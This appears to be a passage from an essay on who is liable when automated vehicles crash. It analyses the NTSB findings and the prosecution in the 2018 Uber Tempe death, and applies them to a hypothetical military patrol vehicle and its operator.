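| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends. An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
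| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer, which switches off the automated driving |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software didn't predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

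The one-second pause was a preset response to false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when the pause began, so the design depended on the driver noticing the danger without help from the car. After the pause, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber had some reason to fear needless braking, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in 18 months, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms.

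Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results may overstate how well the system would have performed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to get both systems running together, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

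Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Over about ten months, their checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, so the company knew that some of its drivers weren't watching the road. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever looked at Vasquez's recordings.

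Vasquez had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because of her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of drivers, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing where she did, probably while impaired by drugs.

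The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

### One prosecution

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a short letter, Polk (2019), the attorney for that county, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons. She returned the question of charges against Vasquez to the first office and recommended further expert analysis of the crash video. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019).

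In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates objected to the lack of charges against her employer Uber, the carmaker Volvo and the road's designer. The complaint about Uber is much stronger than the one about Volvo, because Volvo's emergency braking wasn't active.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said that with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

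The case fits half of Elish's idea very well, because prosecutors charged only the person nearest the crash and not the people who had designed the braking pause or removed the second employee. It fits the other half less well, because Vasquez had more than nominal control. The brakes and steering worked, she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she had more time than the operator in the patrol example.

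The website Visual Expert objects that the NTSB's conclusion about the driver contradicts the agency's own analysis, which stressed how badly people supervise automated cars. Both can be true, because an attentive driver could have stopped and a company could still be foolish to expect a driver to stay attentive for hours. But the NTSB calls Vasquez's longest glance deliberate and her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation, and those descriptions are in tension. If such distraction is typical, a company that tests these cars should plan for it.

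Vasquez's share of the blame also doesn't reduce Uber's. Two people who each leave a gate unlocked can both be fully at fault when the cattle get out. Prosecutors therefore needed a separate reason not to charge the company, and Polk's letter doesn't contain one.

### Records of who was in control

Without the car's records, the case would have depended heavily on Vasquez's account. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Uber supplied the driving data, so the NTSB compared it with data from Volvo's separate recorders, and the two sets agreed where they overlapped. An investigator who has only the operating company's records can't make this check.

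Some of the records were misleading on their own. In the front camera's video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, so the crash looks almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the camera had. A police officer driving the car could make out a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away.

The mode of control at impact is even more misleading. Vasquez's steering had switched off the automated driving 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg. A log that recorded only the mode at impact would therefore show a human driver in full control. A small communication delay also made it unclear whether the car's planned slowdown had begun before she took over.

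It was harder to establish what Vasquez was looking at. Streaming records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the drive. Her lawyers said it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a company phone on her knee. She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and the company phone was on the seat. The camera recorded her eyes but not the phone. The difference matters because a company shares the blame more directly when its messages distract a driver than when the driver is watching television.

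The patrol vehicle's record should include the commands and automated decisions that the ship code calls for logging, along with every alert and mode change, what was on the operator's screen, the software version and who approved the rules. Da Luz adds that records should help investigators determine whether intervention was realistically possible. A log that contains only "operator supervising" would make the operator in the 2.2-second case look negligent.

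The clocks used for the logs must also agree. Suppose the control room's log shows that the operator pressed the stop button at 02:00:10.0, and the vehicle's log shows that it hit the farm worker at 02:00:10.8. The operator acted before the impact if the clocks match, but after it if the control room's clock is a second behind the vehicle's.

### When both had a chance to stop it

Even a perfect record can leave people disputing who is responsible. In the remote-assistance experiment by Colley and colleagues, the car didn't check whether the operator's path was good. Suppose the patrol vehicle works the same way, and the operator draws a path through the long grass where the farm worker is crouching. The vehicle follows it and injures the worker. Either the operator or the designers could have prevented the injury, but the operator expected the vehicle to brake for people, and the designers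 expected operators to keep out of long grass.

Civil courts in many countries can divide compensation between the parties in such a case, but a criminal court can't convict someone of part of an offence. It has to decide whether each person's conduct was bad enough by itself, which depends on what that person had reason to expect. The designers and the army look more blameworthy if the army had told the operator that the vehicle brakes for everyone, while the operator looks more blameworthy if the training had included a warning about long grass.

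The two sides in Tempe disagreed mainly about how much attention a company may demand from one person in a car that nearly always drives itself, and less about the timeline. Logs can't be used to resolve that question, but a rule can settle part of it in advance. British law does this for drivers by protecting them for a set period after the car signals them to take over.

An army could likewise set a minimum warning time and not hold operators responsible for failing to step in when they had less than that. The 2.2 seconds before the vehicle reached the farm worker would be far below any sensible minimum. The officer who approved the patrol would then know beforehand that pointing to the supervisor's stop button would be no defence, and would have good reason to lower the speed or have the grass cut.
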